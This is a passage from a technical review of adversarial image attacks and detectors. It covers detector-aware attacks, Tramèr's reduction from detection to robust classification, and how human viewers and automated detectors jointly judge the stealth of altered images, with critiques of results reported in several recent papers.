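The total variation distance describes one attack, but an attacker who learns about the detector can switch to another. Many perturbations within a distance limit may fool the classifier. An unaware attack picks one without regard to the detector's score, so testing with it measures how the detector handles typical images from one program. A detector-aware attack looks for a perturbation that also scores as clean, which tests the detector on the worst image it can find within the limit.

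An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the unaware attack if they find nothing better. The detector's hit rate against unaware attacks is therefore at best an upper bound on its hit rate against a capable, aware attacker with the same distance limit. The hit rate against the aware attacker may be close to that bound or close to zero.

*Learning to Verify* tests each detector with attacks aimed at that detector's own score. Under a detector-aware PGD attack, the proposed detector reached an AUC of 0.82 but still missed 53.8% of the adversarial images, more than that AUC would suggest. Without training on detector-aware attacks, it missed 99.8% of them and its AUC was 0.0098, which means it rated nearly every adversarial image as cleaner than nearly every clean one.

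*RAID* (2025), a benchmark, found the same pattern in detectors that separate photographs from AI-generated pictures. Attacks with full access to the detector lowered the AUC to 0.00 for five of seven detectors, and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. High scores on unaltered images did not make a detector more robust.

A detector can also miss images from an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated their PGD test on CIFAR-10 with images made on a substitute classifier, which differed from the target by one added layer. LID's detection rate fell from 99.2% to 0.8%. They report the same false-alarm rates for both tests, which suggests that they did not retrain the detector. It had apparently learned to recognize traces of attacks on one particular network.

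In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten published detectors and concluded that adversarial images are "significantly harder to detect than previously appreciated". Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The properties that their designers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were specific to particular attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and others published a second round of re-evaluations. According to Tramèr, the attacks in the two rounds completely broke many of the detectors.

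Tests with detector-aware attacks are now more common, and *GraphRectify* includes four. If a detector withstands such attacks, it may be robust, or the researchers may not have found the attack that defeats it. Tramèr's 2021 paper offers a way to judge which is more likely without running a new attack.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial images is as hard as labelling them correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

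He treats the classifier and detector as one program $f$, which either labels an image or rejects it, written $\bot$. The program is *robust with detection* at distance $\varepsilon$ for an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The program must label the clean image correctly, which rules out a program that rejects everything. It must also either correctly label or reject every altered image within the limit.

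One can use such a program to build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs $f$ and returns the label if there is one. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$ at a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$.

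1. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it.
2. Any image $x'$ that the search finds is close to $x$. By the triangle inequality, $D(x, x') \leq D(x, \hat{x}) + D(\hat{x}, x') \leq \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$.
3. Within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, $f$ only ever returns $y$ or $\bot$. It accepted $x'$, so it must have returned $y$, which is the correct label.

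The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If someone sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The classifier is too slow to run. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. But the construction helps test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. If a detector is as robust as its paper implies, this classifier is equally robust at half the distance, and one can compare its robustness with that of the best real classifiers.

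To make the comparison, Tramèr converts published error rates into a minimum accuracy. An image can go wrong because the classifier mislabels the clean version (rate $r$), the detector flags the clean version ($F$), or it misses the altered one ($1 - H$). The accuracy with detection is therefore at least

$$1 - \big(r + F + (1 - H)\big).$$

One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an L2 distance of 4. Together, these rates imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%. Papers that reported only an AUC could not be used for this calculation, because an AUC does not give a pair of false alarm and miss rates.

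Tramèr examined 14 detectors, including several that appear in Aldahdooh and colleagues' review.

| Detector | Dataset and distance limit | Accuracy implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

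*The implied accuracies are minimums. The last column gives the best results that Tramèr used in his comparison.*

The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time, though none of the papers claimed one. The more likely explanation is that the detectors' hit rates would not hold against every image within the limit, since most had been tested only on fixed attacks.

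Classifiers have improved since then, but the puzzle remains in some cases. The Mahalanobis result implies 81% accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, whereas the hardened classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 was about 74% accurate at the smaller limit of 8/255.

### What the reduction leaves open

The proof doesn't show that any of the 12 results is false. A slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one, in which case a good detector could exist without a breakthrough in practical classification. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but Tramèr thinks it unlikely with current methods, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power, and the construction adds no data.

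The argument also doesn't apply to a paper that claims only to detect certain known attacks. The detector may do that, and it may be useful against attackers who rely on standard programs. But readers would be wrong to treat its hit rate as a measure of robustness against every perturbation of the same size.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This produces more false alarms, because some clean images are also that close to a change in the classifier's answer. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee closely fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier was accurate on 39% of images at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

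The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to patches measured in the usual way, by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, or to unrestricted attacks, which set no distance limit. It also assumes that the detector judges each image separately, so it does not apply to query-history detectors, whose answers depend on what the same user submitted before.

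## Judging one image by both criteria

Whether an adversarial image has to escape people, detectors or both depends on who or what inspects it. Gilmer and colleagues describe attacks in which one or both kinds of inspection are missing. A man who disguises his face has to convince the guards, and also the detector if the camera system includes one. If there are no guards, he only has to get past the program, as does a pirate who streams a boxing match. When an advertisement carries hidden commands for a voice assistant, people in the room may become suspicious, but the device may have no detector. A thief who tries to fool the face recognition on a stolen phone may face neither kind of inspection and can show the camera anything that works.

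In most of these cases the only program is the target classifier, so they are more useful for learning when human viewers matter than when a detector does. Whether a detector matters depends on whether the operator has installed one.

### Who needs an indistinguishable image

Gilmer and colleagues review the examples that defence papers commonly use and argue that few realistic attackers need an image that nobody can tell from its original. An attacker who cannot make one may still succeed with a more visible change or a different starting picture.

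Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A faint change to a licence plate might cause a traffic camera to misread it, but the error would only lead to a human review. Someone might alter a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment when a teller looks at the picture and sees that the amounts don't match, so an ordinary forgery might work better.

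The cheque example shows a drawback of invisible changes for an attacker. A person who has to answer the same question as the classifier can still answer it correctly. For example, a guard who compares a visitor with the photograph the face-recognition system matched will see two different people. Invisibility helps against someone who looks for signs of tampering but does not check the classifier's answer.

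An attacker can sometimes escape both human viewers and automated detectors by submitting unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The pictures contain no change for a viewer or a detector to find. This only works for an attacker who does not need a particular picture.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument in his own subsection. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. A reliable way of altering images can meet these conditions better than waiting for a lucky mistake. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security.

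The best reply to the paper's main argument is its own concession that an attacker whose changes are harder to notice may find it easier to deny the attack and may be able to use it for longer. If reviewers independently flag each altered image with probability $p$, they will inspect $1/p$ altered images on average to catch the attacker, including the one they flag. That is five images if they flag 20% and 1.25 if they flag 80%.

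This is a good reason to make changes less noticeable, but an adversarial image need not be indistinguishable from the original to succeed. It is also a reason to measure how often people notice a change instead of just labelling it "perceptible" or "imperceptible". Reviewers seldom have the original, so in most of these cases the relevant rate is how often people notice a change when they see only one image.

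Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic example might still emerge. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* accepts their argument and speculates that small perturbations remained popular because one short equation defines the problem and researchers don't need to know about a particular application.

### Four attacks, judged by people and by a detector

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tests the same four attacks on people and on a detector. ECLIPSE is introduced in the paper, while SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack are common baselines. All four are black-box attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores. Each altered photographs of cats so that the target classifier would label them "dog".

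The detector calculates each picture's spectrum, which describes how much of the picture consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups, then classifies the spectrum as clean or adversarial. Panebianco and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, with 150 adversarial images per attack, and tested it on images held back from training.

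For the human test, 127 people looked at single pictures and rated how visible any alteration was: "not altered", "slightly visible", "visible but could fool some people" or "very much visible".

| Attack | Adversarial images caught | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 1% | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 26% | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 47% | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 82.34% |
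| Square Attack | 91% | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 8.94% |

*The detector and the survey participants judged images made with different limits on the perturbation.*

People found SimBA-DCT the hardest to notice, but the detector caught it more often than ECLIPSE or SimBA. Square Attack was the easiest for both people and the detector to spot. SimBA-DCT changes mainly the coarse patterns in a picture, which leaves a bright square in the spectrum that the detector examines. A detector that looked for something else might rank the attacks differently. The AUCs for SimBA and SimBA-DCT varied so much between test runs that it is uncertain which of the two is easier to detect.

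### How much weight the comparison can bear

The detector was tested on images with an L∞ limit of 0.1 (about 26/255), while people saw images with a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), so no single image has both a detector result and a human rating. People would probably have noticed more of the changes at 0.1, and the detector would probably have caught fewer images at 0.05. With a common limit, SimBA-DCT might therefore have been more noticeable to people or harder to detect automatically. The least visible attack is plausibly not the least detectable, since steganalysis can catch changes that people rarely notice, but the size of the gap measured here is unreliable.

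The AUCs have a further problem. If one calculates an AUC from yes-or-no answers at a single threshold instead of from scores, it reduces to

$$\frac{1 + H - F}{2},$$

where $H$ and $F$ are again the hit and false-alarm rates. With almost no false alarms, the four hit rates in the table give 0.505, 0.63, 0.735 and 0.955, all within 0.01 of the published AUCs. The published spreads are also about half as large as those of the hit rates, as the formula predicts. Panebianco and colleagues therefore probably used yes-or-no answers.

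If so, the 0.50 for ECLIPSE means only that the detector flagged almost nothing at one strict threshold. A lower threshold might have caught some of the images, but with more false alarms. The detector's 87% accuracy on ECLIPSE is roughly what a program that flags nothing would get. The published accuracies and hit rates imply about seven clean images for every adversarial one, and a detector trained on data that uneven can easily learn to call everything clean. The paper's claim that ECLIPSE achieves "perfect stealthiness" against this kind of detection is too strong.

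The sample was also small. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' steganalysis study used 40,000 altered photographs per attack, and a detector with only 150 examples may miss a pattern it could learn from more data. The attacks were not designed to evade this detector. All the images came from one pair of classes. Fur may hide noise that would stand out on a traffic sign, and a classifier may need a smaller change to mistake a cat for a dog than for a lorry.

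The survey figures are shares of ratings, not of people, although the paper's conclusion describes the result for ECLIPSE as "63% of survey participants". They also include ratings of "slightly visible", which means the viewer suspected an alteration. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher visibility scores to all images, including unaltered photographs, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order.

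Panebianco and colleagues included every attack's version of each photograph in the survey, so participants may have seen several versions of the same picture, which would have helped them spot the differences. The researchers recruited participants through a student mailing list and social media, and believe that most were under 30.

A smaller experiment is better evidence that the two criteria can conflict. Panebianco and colleagues compared ECLIPSE with a version without one processing step. The step lowered the detector's AUC from 0.68 to 0.50, but more than half the participants found the images made with it more visible. Both versions came from the same attack, so differences between whole attack methods cannot explain this result, though the doubts about the AUCs still apply.

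### What else can give an attack away

The spectral detector examines only the finished image. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, and a query-history detector might flag that many. For this reason, Panebianco and colleagues count the number of queries as part of an attack's detectability. SimBA-DCT and Square Attack needed fewer queries than the other two attacks, but the spectral detector caught them more often.

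Websites also compress most uploaded pictures, which can weaken an attack. Panebianco and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression and describe ECLIPSE as achieving "adversarial success in 89% of cases". In those cases, the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops once this confidence exceeds 0.5, so an image that loses 0.25 may no longer be classified as a dog. Only 18.67% of the ECLIPSE images lost less than 0.05, compared with 15.33% for Square Attack and 2% or less for the other two attacks.

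A fair test would measure everything on the same file. If viewers and the detector will receive a compressed copy, the attack success rate should also be measured on that copy.

### Why two averages do not give a joint score

Suppose 80% of an attack's images pass human viewers and 60% pass a detector. These figures do not determine how many pass both, because that also depends on how many images both the viewers and the detector reject.

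| | Viewers reject only images that the detector also catches | The two results are independent | No image fails both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Pass viewers only | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Pass the detector only | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Pass neither | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The general limits follow from counting. Let $a$ be the share that passes viewers, $b$ the share that passes the detector, and $J$ the share that passes both. Images that pass both are part of each group, so $J$ cannot exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$. The share that passes at least one test is $a + b - J$, because adding $a$ and $b$ counts the images in both groups twice. This share cannot exceed 1, so $J$ must be at least $a + b - 1$. It also cannot be negative. Therefore

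$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\leq\; J \;\leq\; \min(a, b).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. There is little reason to expect independence, which would give $ab = 0.48$. Noise in smooth areas is easier for people to see and for some programs to detect, so the same pictures may fail both tests. In a set that mixes recoloured images with faintly grainy ones, the pictures that fail one test may pass the other.

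The difference matters to a defender. If each submitted image escapes both inspections with probability $J$, the attacker submits an average of $1/(1 - J)$ images, up to and including the first one caught. The same pair of averages is consistent with an attacker submitting either 1.7 or 2.5 images.

Applying the limits to Panebianco and colleagues' results shows when averages are enough. The survey and the detector test did not use the same images, but the table treats them as if they had, so it illustrates the method and does not measure the attacks.

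| Attack | Passes viewers | Passes the detector | Possible share passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% | 99% | 61.6% to 62.6% |
| SimBA | 27.2% | 74% | 1.2% to 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 82.3% | 53% | 35.3% to 53.0% |
| Square Attack | 8.9% | 9% | 0% to 8.9% |

ECLIPSE would beat SimBA-DCT however the failures overlapped, because the lowest possible share of its images that meet both criteria is above SimBA-DCT's highest. The order of SimBA and Square Attack would remain unclear, but results on both criteria for each image would settle it.

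### What to record for each image

A researcher could avoid the problem by recording three results for every attempted image $i$. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the target classifier mislabels the image and 0 otherwise. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the detector misses it at a stated false-alarm rate and 0 otherwise. Viewers may disagree, so let $v_i$ be the share of them who accept the image. Over $n$ attempts, the joint success rate is

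$$J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, m_i\, v_i.$$

An image that fools the classifier, escapes the detector and convinces seven out of ten viewers contributes 0.7, but an image that doesn't fool the classifier contributes nothing, no matter how convincing it looks.

Counting every attempt keeps an attack that works only on easy pictures from looking good. If an attack succeeds on 50% of images, and 40% to 60% of the successful images pass both the viewers and the detector, the joint rate over all attempts is 20% to 30%. AdvPP got the best ratings in Scooter's first six studies but succeeded on only 8% of photographs, so its joint rate could not have exceeded 8% even with perfect ratings and no detector. In Panebianco and colleagues' study, Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 photographs.

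Clean images should go through the same inspections to provide a baseline. In *Hide and Seek*, people without a reference accepted only about 76% of clean images. With such viewers, a joint rate of 70% would be close to the best possible result, even though it sounds moderate.

The average also suits only an attacker who has to use whatever picture comes next. An attacker who can choose the picture, as in several of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, may need only one that works. Publishing results for each image would show whether an attack produces a few excellent images or many mediocre ones, which the average cannot show.

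### How papers from 2023 to 2026 report both criteria

In *AFLOW*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack meant to be both hard to see and hard to detect. They are a different team from those behind *Hide and Seek* and the steganalysis study. They call the attack's images "indistinguishable" from the originals but did not test this with viewers. Their evidence is sample pictures and eight computed measures, including an SSIM of 0.995 and an LPIPS of 0.010.

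They tested detection with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and Res-Flow. The AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.62 and 0.65 on pictures of house numbers. The same detectors had AUCs above 0.90 on images from FGSM and BIM, a repeated version of FGSM.

The computed similarity measures come from ImageNet-style photographs, while the detector results come from much smaller pictures in other collections. Good scores on each therefore do not show that any single image both resembles its original and evades detectors.

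The success rates in the paper are also inconsistent with the quality scores. The main result is a success rate of up to 96.73% on the ImageNet-style photographs, with no pixel value changing by more than 1 out of 255. Every image within that limit has a PSNR of at least 48.1 dB, but Liu and colleagues report an average of 36.8 dB. If they calculated PSNR in the usual way, the quality scores must come from images with larger changes.

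One of their comparisons also seems to contain an error. It lists values between 7 and 12 for the UQI (the forerunner of SSIM) of three rival attacks, but UQI cannot exceed 1. These values were probably swapped with the L2 distances. If so, two of the rivals have a better UQI than AFLOW, contrary to the claim that AFLOW's is the best.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on most papers by comparing attacks at the same success rate. It studies attacks prepared on one classifier and used against others. At a limit of 16/255, the standard PGD attack succeeded 32% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.155, while a stronger attack, OPS, succeeded 96% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.293. Comparing visibility by these LPIPS scores alone is unfair to OPS, which could use a smaller limit and still succeed as often as PGD.

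They therefore ran each attack at limits from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted its success rate against its quality scores. An attack counts as better than another if it has a better quality score at the same success rate. In a test with a different starting classifier, they compared attacks at a success rate of about 63%. Their modified version of OPS had an LPIPS of 0.042, while three rival attacks designed to be hard to see had values from 0.156 to 0.320.

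Dai and colleagues used nine quality measures. Six compare the image with its original, two score it alone, and one compares whole sets of images. The measures sometimes ranked attacks differently. At 16/255, PGD scored better than OPS on LPIPS and the Fréchet Inception Distance, but worse on NIQE.

Dai and colleagues tested no human viewers, and they acknowledge that studies with people are the natural next step. Images with a better score at 16/255 may still look visibly changed, because Laidlaw and colleagues' participants often noticed changes at half that limit. The main experiments also include no detector. But the design would suit a joint test in which researchers could show viewers the images at each limit, run a detector on the same images, and then compare attacks at equal success rates. This would avoid the mismatch between the survey and the detector test in Panebianco and colleagues'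 study.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports both criteria for a backdoor attack. It describes the attack's changes as "visually subtle" based on computed distances, without a viewing test. The average LPIPS is only 0.0335, but the average PSNR is 24.76 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 15/255 per pixel value. The mean squared error is more than three times that of the faint grain in the earlier example of noise at 8/255. The two measures give such different impressions that a test with people would be especially useful. *Hide and Seek* had already shown that researchers can test backdoor images this way.

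Feng and colleagues also tested five existing backdoor detectors. Three performed close to chance, and the other two produced similar results for clean and altered images. These tests, like those in *AFLOW*, used attacks that were not designed around the detectors. That matters less for a claim that an attack escapes a detector than for a claim that the detector is robust. For a claim of escape, it matters more whether the researchers gave the detector a chance to learn the new attack. Panebianco and colleagues did so by training on images from each attack, though only a small number.

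For a backdoor, a joint score also has to specify when the inspection takes place. One inspector may check the training images before the classifier learns from them, and another may check the images people submit later. Feng and colleagues use one mark in the training images and different marks afterwards, so the two inspectors never see the same alteration. An attack could pass the first check and fail the second, and an average over both sets of images would hide this.
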